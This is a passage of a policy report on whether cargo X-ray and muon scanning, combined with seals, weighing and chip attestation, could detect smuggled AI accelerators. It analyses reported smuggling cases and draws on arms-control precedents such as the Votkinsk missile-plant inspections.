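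The unfinished software was supposed to spare officers from studying every image. Its task was simpler than detecting accelerators would be, since it only had to recognize very heavy elements.

### How much cargo customs scans now

The table shows the most recent official figures for imaging, not radiation detection. CBP checks every container that enters the country by land or sea for radiation, but this check would not reveal accelerators.

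| Traffic | Share imaged | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers entering the US by sea | about 5% | 2016 | CBO |
| Commercial vehicles entering by land | 27% | fiscal year 2024 | Benedict |
| Commercial vehicles entering from Mexico | 32% | February 2025 | GAO |
| Passenger vehicles entering by land | 8% | fiscal year 2024 | Benedict |
| Rail containers at crossings with a rail scanner | 100% | 2025 | GAO |
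| Containers leaving the US | no routine imaging | 2016 | CBO |

The seaport figure is a decade old, so the present share may differ. None of the figures covers air cargo, which carries most accelerators.

U.S. Congress' *Securing America's Ports Act* (2021) required a plan to scan, by 2027, all vehicles and freight trains that enter the country by land. CBP estimated that this would take 434 large scanners. By early 2025 it had ordered 153, and it did not expect to finish installing those until December 2029.

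Benedict reports that the estimated cost of installing one multi-energy portal rose from $1.3 million to $4.1 million in three years. Large scanners were available for use 90 percent of the time in fiscal year 2024, below the target of 95 percent. Officials at all four field offices that GAO visited said they did not always have enough staff to fully use the new portals. In June 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked CBP to explain its plans for deploying the scanners, according to MeriTalk.

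CBP also has a target of inspecting all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containers, but it has not clearly defined the term or reported results. A program for accelerators would need to define "high-risk" clearly from the start, because its efficiency would depend mainly on which shipments officers selected.

### Who could scan exports and transit cargo

All these programs check goods entering the United States. Export controls on accelerators apply to goods that leave the country or move between other countries. A server built in Taiwan and flown to Malaysia may never pass through a US scanner.

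The obstacle to scanning goods leaving the United States is mainly practical. US export regulations already allow customs officers to inspect goods declared for export, but CBP does not routinely image outgoing containers, and its new portals are in lanes for incoming traffic. Officers would need scanning equipment on the export side, especially at airports.

In other countries, local authorities control the cargo. The United States works with them at about 58 ports through the Container Security Initiative. US officers use shipping data to choose containers, and the host country's customs service scans them before loading. As Bakshi and colleagues describe it, the program covers only containers bound for the United States. For accelerators going from Singapore to a third country, for example, Singapore's customs service would have to do the scanning under Singapore's own laws.

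The United States could provide the equipment. The U.S. Code allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to lend or give scanners to foreign land and sea ports. The provision does not mention airports, so a program for accelerators might need a different legal basis.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, prohibits countries from unnecessarily delaying or restricting goods that are only passing through. A scan of a minute or two would probably be easier to justify under this rule than a week-long examination. Officers would have a stronger case for opening a transit shipment if they had specific evidence, such as a mismatch between the image and the manifest.

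Biesecker, writing in the trade publication Defense Daily, reported that some foreign governments had begun to discuss whether the United States should scan containers bound for their ports if it demanded the same of them. CBO estimated that such an arrangement could roughly double the cost of scanning all US-bound containers. Reciprocity could be an advantage for accelerators, because an international agreement could require each country to scan its own exports of a small and well-defined group of products.

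Governments could also make a scan a condition of the export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security could require a radiograph, much as it already requires laboratory tests for shipments to China. The exporter would then have to arrange the scan, whether or not customs had a machine at the airport. But the condition would apply only to declared accelerators, because someone who exports them under a false description does not apply for a license.

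## What scans would have shown in known smuggling cases

Court papers and official statements describe several smuggling cases in enough detail to estimate what cargo scans would have shown. Many of these details are still allegations, and every estimate is an inference from the earlier calculations.

### Servers in transit through Kuala Lumpur

Until mid-2025, Malaysia had no permit rule for accelerators passing through the country. That June, its trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law (Fortune, 2025). On July 14, under pressure from the United States, the government issued a directive restricting the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, 2025). Anyone who wants to move controlled chips through Malaysia must now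 notify the trade ministry at least 30 days ahead.

Before the rule, a shipper could truthfully describe an AI server without needing a Malaysian permit. Smugglers now have a reason to lie about the goods to avoid the permit requirement, and a scan can check for that kind of lie.

Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips on June 5, 2026. The shipper had declared them as computer components, according to The Star's *Bid to smuggle AI chips worth RM52mil foiled in KLIA* (2026). The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that they had arrived by air in the airport's free trade zone. On October 15, officers found 30 more servers in the same zone. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that these were worth about $12.2 million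 and had been declared as "electric components." Both shipments came from an unnamed Asian country and were bound for another.

Customs suspects one syndicate was behind both. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports at least five linked cases. Officers had detained one suspect by late June, and the investigation was still open in October. Customs has not said what prompted either inspection.

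The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, which is plausible for current machines with eight accelerators. The June servers were worth about $180,000 each, so they may have held older or fewer chips.

A high-energy radiograph of the October shipment would have shown 30 large, nearly identical machines, and a view from above might have shown eight heat sinks in each. Electric components usually travel as many small parts in cartons, so an officer would have had a good reason to open the crates. The June description, "computer components", is looser and could cover an empty server chassis, but a complete server would have looked much denser. Muons would have shown a load of medium density, which fits either description.

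This assumes that the airport's scanner was strong enough to penetrate servers, and many air cargo scanners are not. A weaker one would still have shown large dark blocks of equal size.

### The relabeled GPUs of Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation into a network that sent Nvidia GPUs to China, has led to the convictions of Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global. Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Over about eight months, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their recipients.

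Two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reports. A Houston judge postponed what appears to be their trial in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The allegations against Yuan matter most for imaging. Fox, a Commerce Department agent, set them out under oath in *Criminal Complaint* (2025).

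According to Fox, GPUs arrived at US warehouses, where workers covered the Nvidia labels with new ones for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. Export filings listed the goods as "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board", with the control classification blank and a statement that no license was required. Some shipments went to an air freight facility near Toronto airport. A bill of lading for three other pallets listed a Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient.

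The scheme failed after agents interviewed a representative of the company that ran a New Jersey warehouse. They learned that 14 pallets were waiting there and 26 more were on the way. An undercover agent visited two days later and asked a worker why they were changing the labels, and the worker said it was for "export purposes". Agents then detained about $30 million worth of hardware, including 91 boards that each hold eight H200s.

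New labels do not change a radiograph. If the boards had their heat sinks attached, a sharp view from above would have shown two rows of four metal blocks on each board. Software trained on genuine Nvidia boards might have recognized them. An officer with nothing to compare them to would have had little reason to object, because "adapter" can mean almost any circuit board that connects two devices.

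The invoice for the three pallets listed 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". If that quantity was correct, and nothing in the affidavit contradicts it, a scan that found 23 boards would have matched the declared count and made the shipment look more legitimate.

A second batch had a more specific false description. Fox says that 85 A100 modules, in 26 boxes on one pallet, were booked to fly from Newark to Taipei via San Francisco as "contactors controller". Contactors are electrically operated switches for heavy currents, and they contain coils and iron cores. These look different in a scan from rows of finned heat sinks on small boards, so a reference image of the declared product could have exposed the lie. But an employee of Yuan's company had already told agents about the GPUs and sent them photographs of the boxes.

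### ALX Solutions

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang with using ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California, to export AI chips to China without a license. Reuters journalist Freifeld reported that the chips included H100s.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the company sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The money for the goods, including one payment of $1 million, came from companies in Hong Kong and China, never from the forwarders. Prosecutors also cite export records and messages on the defendants' phones about shipping through Malaysia to evade the controls.

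Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reports that in June 2026 a court in the same federal district sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The defendant may have been one of the two.

Prosecutors say the papers for a December 2024 ALX shipment carried a false label. The prosecutors' wording suggests that ALX declared GPUs but hid that they needed a license. If so, this is the hardest of these cases to catch with a scanner, because the image would have shown GPUs, as declared.

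Cooling fans might have helped officers tell gaming cards from data-center cards. Gaming cards often have two or three fans, while data-center cards usually have none of their own, and a sharp X-ray image could show the magnets and coils in the fan motors. Low-energy scanners would suit this task, though they penetrate servers poorly. But some legal workstation cards also lack the usual gaming fans, and nobody appears to have tested whether officers can tell the types apart. Muon scans would not have helped because the hardware is too light.

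### The Super Micro indictment

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, a US manufacturer. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Super Micro is not a defendant. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. Sun pleaded guilty under an agreement of November 12, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

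The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and claimed to be their final user. Many allegedly went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer in Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth reached China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025.

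A scan on the first part of the route would have shown genuine AI servers, as declared. The number of units and the models could also have matched the declaration, because the alleged lie was about who would use the servers.

The journey to China offered a better opportunity for scanning. At the October price from Kuala Lumpur, $510 million would buy about 1,250 servers, or some 42 container loads of 30. This is an estimate because the indictment covers several server models. If customs had scanned a random 5 percent of such loads, it would have had about an 88 percent chance of scanning at least one. X-rays pass through unmarked boxes, so the officer would have seen the servers. But the scan would have revealed a violation only if the shipping papers listed the cargo as something else, and prosecutors have not described those papers publicly.

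Prosecutors allege that the defendants put thousands of non-working dummy servers in rented warehouses after the real machines had left for China. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025, EconoTimes reports. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-center space.

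A stack of sealed boxes with the right labels resembles the example of the eight declared servers. If the replicas were hollow, like the shells in that example, a radiograph or a scale would have exposed them. Their mean squared muon deflection would also have been less than a third of a genuine server's, a difference that ideal detectors could measure in under a minute. Replicas with realistic heat sinks and the right weight could have passed all three tests, and inspectors would have had to switch them on to identify them.

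Getting a scanner to the warehouse would have been harder than taking the images. At 30 servers per container, 2,107 servers would fill about 70 containers, which a fast truck portal could scan in half an hour. Loading the servers and driving them to the portal would take far longer than checking a random sample by hand.

### Results by case

The table assumes a high-energy X-ray scanner with a view from above.

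| Case and legal status | Declared as | Route | What exposed it | Likely X-ray result | Likely muon result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, June 2026: under investigation | Computer components | By air to the free trade zone, for re-export within Asia | Customs inspection, trigger not public | Complete servers, probably worth opening | Fits the declaration |
| Kuala Lumpur, October 2026: under investigation | Electric components | Through the same zone, for re-export within Asia | Customs inspection, trigger not public | Complete servers, a clear mismatch | Fits the declaration |
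| Gatekeeper, SANDKYAN boards: charges, not-guilty pleas | Adapters | To Hong Kong, and to an air freight site near Toronto | Warehouse interview, undercover visits | Suspicious only with a reference image | Little information |
| Gatekeeper, 85 modules: charges, not-guilty pleas | Contactor controllers | Booked by air to Taiwan | Informant in the company | Mismatch if officers had a reference for contactors | Little information |
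| ALX Solutions: charges, possibly one sentence | Apparently GPUs that needed no license | To forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Cited evidence: export records, payments, phones | Fits the declaration unless cooling differs visibly | Little information |
| Super Micro, shipments to the buyer: charges, one guilty plea reported | AI servers | From the US, often via Taiwan, to Southeast Asia | Trigger not public | Fits the declaration | Fits the declaration |
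| Super Micro, dummy servers: same charges | Genuine servers in storage | None, displayed in warehouses | Cited evidence: camera recordings | Exposes hollow replicas | Exposes hollow replicas |

### Which deceptions imaging can address

Imaging most directly addresses false descriptions of the goods. In this exercise, it worked best when the declared product differed in size or structure from the actual cargo, as with servers declared as electric components. Vague words such as "adapter" weaken the test because they fit many products. Customs could therefore make the same scanner more useful by requiring exporters of electronics to state a model number and the number of units per box.

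A scan cannot show that a declared end user is false. The Super Micro buyer is the largest example, and ALX may be another. According to The Sun (Malaysia), the affidavit in the ALX case describes more than 200 H100s bought for supposed customers in Singapore and Japan. In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a man signed a certificate naming a Thai company as the end user of 500 servers. The sale fell through, so there was no cargo to scan. Payment records and checks on the buyer are much better suited to detecting false end users.

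Diversion after delivery can also escape a scan at export, because the goods still match the papers when they leave. Imaging can help later, if someone scans the goods again as they leave the second country or counts them at their destination. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips ended up in China, EconoTimes reports. If so, inspectors could have counted the servers at the declared site without a scanner and found 74 missing, unless replicas had replaced them.

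The accounts of these cases do not mention accelerators hidden inside other goods. The Star describes drugs hidden this way at the same airport in June 2026, when officers found 4,760 vape cartridges, believed to contain methamphetamine, inside computer cases. A radiograph would probably have shown many small objects where a circuit board and a power supply belong. Scanners are good at revealing such substitutions, but the known accelerator smugglers relied mainly on paperwork.

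### Whether a scanner started any of these cases

The official accounts of the US cases do not attribute any discovery to a scanner. Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China’s AI Factories* says customs scanners discovered the ALX shipments, but the Justice Department's account cites only records, payments and messages, so there is no reliable evidence that a scanner found them. The Malaysian inspections could have begun with a scanner image, a tip or a document check.

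This is weak evidence against imaging. US customs does not routinely scan containers that leave the country, so scanners had little chance of catching the outbound shipments. Agencies may also leave scans out of press releases to protect their methods.

### What the known cases leave out

Smuggling cases become public when a scheme fails, and how it fails affects what outsiders learn about it. The Gatekeeper network stored its goods with a company whose representative talked to agents, and the alleged Super Micro conspirators worked in front of security cameras. The table would not include a group that avoided such mistakes.

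The bias can distort how common each smuggling method appears. In an invented example, smugglers use false descriptions and false end users equally often, and the authorities expose 10 percent of the first kind and 1 percent of the second. Known cases would then include ten false descriptions for every false end user. In the United States, false end users could instead be overrepresented, because investigators follow payments and company records more closely than outgoing cargo.

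The same problem limits any estimate of smuggling volume from prosecutions, but the cases do suggest a minimum. Hsu's plea covers at least $160 million worth of GPUs, including failed attempts, and the alleged Super Micro diversions in spring 2025 add at least $510 million. The October servers in Kuala Lumpur cost about $51,000 per accelerator if each server held eight. The hardware that agents detained in New Jersey, much of it older or not installed in servers, comes to about $21,000 per accelerator if its servers and unidentified boards also held eight each. At these prices, the combined $670 million corresponds to roughly 13,000 to 32,000 accelerators.

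If all $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to the Southeast Asian buyer had gone to China, which prosecutors do not allege, the range would be about 52,000 to 127,000 chips. Even the high end is less than 1 percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The true total could be much larger, because these figures come from only two investigations and leave out undiscovered schemes.

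## Earlier uses of imaging to verify sealed contents

Arms control has two precedents for checking a declared shipment without opening it. From 1990, American inspectors X-rayed missiles in closed rail cars as they left a Soviet factory. More recently, physicists have used muons to test whether sealed casks still hold all their spent nuclear fuel. In both cases the inspectors knew what should be inside and looked for a specific discrepancy.

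### The missile plant at Votkinsk

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. The Votkinsk plant, which had made the SS-20, went on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. According to The Moscow Times (2012), US inspectors had to make sure no SS-20 left the plant inside a slightly larger SS-25.

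The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant. Missiles had to leave through one monitored gate, called the portal. The plant could have no more than two other exits, which sensors watched, and inspectors could patrol the perimeter. Size and weight determined how closely they could examine each shipment:

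1. The Soviets had to declare, in advance, any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage.
2. Inspectors could measure and weigh every vehicle. They had to let it go if it was too small or too light.
3. If a large vehicle supposedly held no such missile, inspectors could look for containers big enough to hide one. The Soviets then had to show that these containers did not.
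4. If the declaration listed a missile at least as large and heavy as the banned type, inspectors could measure, weigh and image its canister. They could also look inside a canister eight times a year.

Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. They inspected missile stages as well as any cargo longer than 3.68 meters and wider than 1.02 meters, so most ordinary traffic could leave without close inspection.

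The imaging system at Votkinsk was called CargoScan. A cable pulled the rail car past a high-energy X-ray source, and the inspectors measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, according to the official US history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists website. They probably chose the second stage because the protocol allowed a permitted missile to have one stage, but no more than one, that outwardly resembled a stage of a banned missile. If the first stage looked like one from a banned missile, the inspectors could therefore measure the second to tell whether the missile was permitted.

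The protocol's imaging clause does not limit how much of the missile inspectors could see. But CargoScan needed to show only the outline of one stage, far less than an engineer would want to know about a rival's missile.

The eight interior viewings gave inspectors a second check. If the plant had shipped a hypothetical 80 missiles in a year, inspectors could have opened one canister in ten, so the Soviets could not have relied only on defeating the X-ray scan.

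### The dispute of March 1990

In late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to CargoScan's storage of data on magnetic tape, its joint operating procedures and its X-ray safety rules. The American site commander, Roy Peterson, answered each point and cited the treaty, but the Soviets still did not accept that the system was ready. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets also worried about how the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and which design details they might reveal.

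On March 1, a rail car carrying a missile left the plant. The American inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to move the car into a nearby building, where the Americans kept it in sight for eight days. Lifflander writes that the plant faced fines for late delivery, which the Soviets put at $27,000.

On the evening of March 9, the Soviets announced that the car would leave without a scan. Peterson used the right to look inside, and the Soviets opened the canister. The inspectors saw three stages by flashlight. An SS-20 has two, so the missile appeared to be a permitted SS-25. Two more missile cars left the same day after only a manual inspection, so CargoScan had imaged none of the three.

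US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, the experts agreed on technical and operational changes. According to the official history, these changes met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the agreed rules. By the end of March, inspectors were scanning missile cars. Lifflander reports that the United States classed the incident as an "ambiguity" in the treaty, not a violation.

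### What the parties had left open

The parties established the right to take images in December 1987 but agreed on the details much later. In 1988, they decided to apply their first inspection procedures "provisionally", according to the official history. In June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect, the Soviets still had to approve CargoScan's technical documents, equipment and operating procedures.

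The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed that December, required the inspecting side to send an inventory ten days before delivering equipment and to provide the manuals before using it. The host could examine the equipment and watch its installation and testing. A machine that could do anything unrelated to the treaty had to leave the country.

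Even so, the two sides disagreed two months later about whether the scanner was ready. Imaging began almost 22 months after the treaty took effect. The fallback was also incomplete, because inspectors looked inside only one of the three canisters.

Later agreements also specified equipment in detail. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the monitoring equipment for factory gates and explains how inspectors may use it. Under New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, Russia examined new American radiation detectors for 30 days before approving them, according to Sandia Lab News.

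An agreement on scanning AI accelerators would need to settle the beam energy, the resolution and who keeps the images. It should also define a test for whether a scanner is ready, and state what inspectors may do with a shipment if the scanner breaks down. Accelerator models change much faster than missiles, so the parties would need a way to approve reference images of new products without months of negotiation.

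### Muon measurements of sealed fuel casks

Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, and operators often store it in heavily shielded casks. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put tamper-evident seals on the lids. If a seal fails, the operator may have to return the cask to a cooling pool and open it, which is expensive. X-rays can't replace opening the cask because the shielding and fuel can total more than 100 radiation lengths, compared with about 2.3 for a DGX B300 server.

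Durham, Poulson and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of spent nuclear fuel in sealed dry storage casks*, used muons to inspect a cask at Idaho National Laboratory. The cask had room for 24 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of fuel rods, and held 18. The team placed two detectors, each 1.2 meters square, on opposite sides of the cask. Because the cask was 2.7 meters wide, they had to move the detectors through nine combinations of positions, which took about 90 days.

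The team then compared the average muon deflection in each column of the cask with a simulation of a full cask:

| Places in the column | Assemblies present | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Consistent with an empty cask |
| 4 | 1 | 7 standard deviations below a full cask |
| 6 | 6 | 1.6 standard deviations below a full cask |
| 6 | 5 | 2.3 standard deviations below a full cask |
| 4 | 4 | Matched neither a full nor an empty cask, with limited data |
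| 2 | 2 | No usable data, because wind shook a detector |

The muon scan clearly showed the column with three missing assemblies. The evidence for a single missing assembly was much weaker, since a full column also measured 1.6 standard deviations too low. Durham and colleagues had expected a small shortfall in the full column because some muons also crossed the emptier columns beside it. They estimate that another month of measurement would halve the uncertainty for the column with one assembly missing. They suggest that a result like 2.3 standard deviations could justify measuring for longer in a real inspection.

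Simulations promise faster results:

- *Cosmic ray muon computed tomography of spent nuclear fuel* (2016) locates missing assemblies in less than two days, using a detector that completely surrounds the cask.
- *Verifying Spent Fuel Containers Before Deep Geological Storage with Cosmic Ray Muons* (2019) finds that 24 hours are enough to show that someone has removed an assembly or replaced it with a lead dummy.
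- *Fast verification of spent nuclear fuel dry casks using cosmic ray muons* (2021) detects one missing assembly in about an hour by comparing the muon data with those for a full cask, without forming a detailed image.

The European project MUTOMCA has since tested muon tomography at a storage site in Grafenrheinfeld, Germany. *Muon tomography for re-verification of spent fuel casks (the MUTOMCA project)* (Bonomi, Andreetto and colleagues, 2023) describes a field test of just over five weeks on two casks, each built to hold 19 fuel assemblies. One was full of fuel, and the other contained three dummy assemblies without fuel rods. Radiation from the casks added about 11 false signals to each recorded event, which software had to filter out.

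The team analyzed the data in two ways. *Experimental results of muon tomography of spent nuclear fuel casks* (Andreetto, Aymanns and colleagues, 2026) reports that images based on how many muons the cask absorbed could distinguish the dummies from fuel. Images based on muon scattering were significantly worse with real data than in simulations. The talk's abstract cites the limited range of angles that the detectors could cover as a reason. The earlier estimates for servers assume ideal detectors, so they may also be too optimistic.

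A fuel assembly in the Idaho cask takes up about 0.18 cubic meters, almost as much as a DGX B300, but is full of uranium. A dummy assembly made of cheap metal therefore differs from a real one in density and atomic number, whereas a dummy server could contain the same metals as a real server.

Measuring time is less of a problem for servers. The Idaho team recorded 360,000 to 810,000 muon tracks in total. Ideal detectors above and below a DGX B300 would collect that many in roughly one and a half to three hours, because most muons come from above and the server needs no thick shielding. (These are calculations from the published dimensions and track counts.)

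*Cosmic Ray Muon Radiography Applications in Safeguards and Arms Control* (Durham, 2018) also describes a way to count nuclear warheads while revealing less of their design. Some muons stop in uranium and cause it to emit neutrons. Researchers located three 20-kilogram uranium cubes in 24 hours by recording only muons that coincided with neutrons. AI accelerators contain no material that would produce a comparable signal.

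### Five conditions for checking accelerators

The table compares the two precedents with two places where inspectors might scan accelerators.

| Condition | Votkinsk | Fuel casks | Accelerator factory or export warehouse | Busy port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | One missile in each canister | About 20 assemblies in each cask | Many units of a few known models | 500 to 600 containers an hour at a large terminal, with mixed goods |
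| Difference sought | Size of the second stage | A missing assembly or a dummy | From a missing server to a different chip | Accelerators among other electronics |
| Time available | Long enough to scan each car | Weeks or months | Minutes to hours before collection | About a minute |
| Known exit | One portal, two other monitored exits | The cask stays in place | Loading docks, although cards fit through any door | Many routes, some of which avoid the port |
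| Owner's consent | Given by treaty, then disputed | Given under nuclear safeguards | Possible as a license or treaty condition | Customs can require a scan, but a smuggler will not help |

A factory could meet most of these conditions for complete servers and racks. It could present the units one at a time, in the same position and without other cargo around them, and supply a genuine unit as the reference. Even slow methods might then be practical. At the earlier estimate of 18 minutes per server, a CT scanner running continuously could check 80 DGX B300 servers (640 accelerators) a day. A port could do this only for a few selected shipments.

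The physical difference is the hardest condition to meet. At Votkinsk, the parties could rely on features that both sides knew, and they agreed to identify SS-20 launch vehicles by counting their six axles. Inspectors could similarly count the compute trays in an NVIDIA rack, but this would not distinguish a GB200 rack from a GB300 rack, because both have the same number. Weight would not reliably distinguish models either. The INF memorandum accepted measurements of treaty-limited missiles and equipment that differed from the declared figures by less than 3 percent. Under such a rule, Lenovo's H200 and B200 servers could pass for each other, because their weights differ by only about 2 percent.

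The missile plant's size limits would not work for accelerators. Even a complete GB300 rack is only about 2.3 to 2.5 meters tall, which is under the 3.68-meter limit at Magna. Inspectors could set a lower limit for racks, but a single accelerator card is small enough to carry out in a bag. A factory that makes cards would therefore need to control what employees take out as well as what leaves by truck. An assembly plant could also compare the number of accelerators it receives with the number in the servers it ships.

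A government might get consent more easily from a company than from a rival state, because it could make scanning a condition of an export license. The INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was reciprocal, with Soviet inspectors in Utah while American inspectors were at Votkinsk. A country that only imports accelerators has no comparable factory to open to inspectors, so it might have to offer access to its data centers instead.

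Ports already use similar machines. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes a high-energy X-ray system at the Port of Tacoma, Washington, as a direct descendant of the one at Votkinsk. But ports lack the single product, controlled exit and cooperative owner that made the task at Votkinsk manageable.

The factory gate was also a better place to look for banned missiles than it would be for diverted accelerators. An SS-20 leaving Votkinsk would have been a violation in itself, while accelerators normally leave the factory legally and may be diverted weeks later. In Operation Gatekeeper, workers allegedly changed the labels at warehouses after the GPUs had left the manufacturer. An export warehouse is closer to where such mislabeling begins, but inspectors would have to know which one to monitor.

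## Combining scans with seals, serial numbers and powered-on checks

When an exporter declares a shipment of accelerators, inspectors know in advance where it will start and what it should contain, so they can combine a scan with cheaper checks that cover the scan's weak points. The sequence below is a design exercise that follows the crate from the earlier example, which holds eight DGX B300 servers (64 accelerators) and weighs 1,661 kilograms.

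### From factory to data center

At the factory, the manufacturer records the serial number of every server and accelerator in the order, along with the public key that matches the secret key stored in each chip. Inspectors can use this list to check whether a chip is one of the declared 64, but a chip on the list may never have gone into the crate. Printed serial numbers are also weak evidence because, as Avellar and Grunewald warn, someone may be able to forge them on chips and racks.

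Workers then pack the crate and weigh it. If a listed server were missing, the crate would weigh too little. But a scale cannot detect ballast of the right weight, and moisture that made the packaging 2 percent heavier could hide the loss of about 6 kilograms of parts.

Next, an inspector closes the crate with a numbered seal that shows damage if anyone opens it. This addresses the main weakness of weighing, since a thief who swapped a server for something equally heavy would have to get past the seal first. The seal can't reveal anything that was wrong before the inspector applied it, and it only helps if an honest person examines it later. The logistics firm that allegedly repacked the Super Micro servers would have had to break any seals, but a buyer who was part of the scheme would have been very unlikely to report that.

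Inspectors take the first image right after sealing and store it with the seal number. They compare the image with a scan of a genuine product. As in the earlier example, this comparison would probably reveal empty server shells but not weaker chips in a genuine chassis.

If the crate changes planes on the way, inspectors can take a second image at the transit airport and compare it with the first. A difference would expose a substitution even if someone had matched the weight and replaced the seal with a convincing copy. The second image can't reveal whether someone swapped a chip for a similar one, or anything that happens after the crate leaves the airport.

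The seal and weight checks on arrival cover that last leg. Few data centers have a cargo scanner, but a pallet scale is easy to provide. As an illustration with invented rates, if the seal check, the weight check and the scan each missed half of all substitutions, and their errors were independent, only one substitution in eight would pass all three. The errors may not be independent, because a thief who prepares carefully for one check has probably prepared for the others.

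Finally, inspectors test chips that the data center has switched on. In this test, called attestation, their computer sends each chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the computer checks the signature against the public key from the factory's list. A dummy can't sign the number, and a substituted chip signs with the wrong key, so the test catches substitutions that a scan misses. If inspectors tested only one server out of eight, they would miss a single substituted server seven times out of eight. But the customer has to switch on all eight to use them, so testing every chip would take little extra work.

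Attestation fails if someone has extracted the secret key from a genuine chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting this key the main security issue for chips that report their own location. Someone can also remove a chip from the building the day after it passes the test.

If inspectors tested every chip on arrival, they would notice any loss in transit even without a scan. Earlier scans and seal checks would reveal the loss sooner and narrow down where it happened. If the images match at the transit airport but the seal is broken at the data center, investigators need to question only the companies that handled the crate on the last leg.

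### Comparing two images of the same crate

Software can check a sealed crate more easily than it can search unknown cargo, because it only has to detect changes. It compares the new scan with an earlier scan of the same crate, so it doesn't need to recognize a server.

Such a comparison could also reveal much smaller details. A single image can't show a chip package because of the parts above and below it. If the crate is undisturbed, these other parts look the same in both images and cancel out when the software subtracts one from the other. With a powerful 9 MV source, chance alone would make a pixel differ by only about 0.16 percent between the two images. The removal of a single package would change the beam about 30 times as much. (This is a calculation from the earlier estimates and assumes perfect alignment.)

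The scans are unlikely to align perfectly because goods shift in transit. If a server moved by half a pixel, or 2.5 millimeters, the pixels along the edges of its heat sinks could change by about 15 percent, three times the effect of a missing package. Software could correct for a sideways slide by shifting the image back, but a tilt is harder to correct because it changes how the parts overlap in the image. Tilting a DGX B300 by one degree moves its top about 8 millimeters sideways relative to its base. Loose cables can also move. In practice, the comparison might reliably detect a missing server or heat sink but not a missing chip.

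The two scanners may also differ. By the earlier estimates, the crate's servers let through about 26 percent of 5 MeV X-rays, but only about 7 percent of the beam from a 2.5 MeV air cargo machine. Software can convert both readings to steel equivalent, but an error of 1 centimeter of steel would equal a 22 percent change in a 5 MeV beam, more than enough to hide a chip. A whole server, equivalent to about 5 centimeters of steel, should still be detectable. A different viewing direction is a more serious problem. The airports would therefore need to use similar machines and scan the crate in the same orientation.

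Comparing two images of a crate can't reveal a substitution made before the first image, because both images show the same decoy. An independent inspector therefore has to watch the packing or compare the first image with a genuine product. Inspectors also have to protect the stored image, for example with a digital signature, so that nobody can replace it with one that matches the altered crate.

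Muon scans add little to these checks. Two ten-minute scans with ideal detectors would be barely enough to reveal that a GB300 rack had lost one of its 18 compute trays. A scale would detect the missing 29 kilograms in seconds.

### Checks that work without imaging

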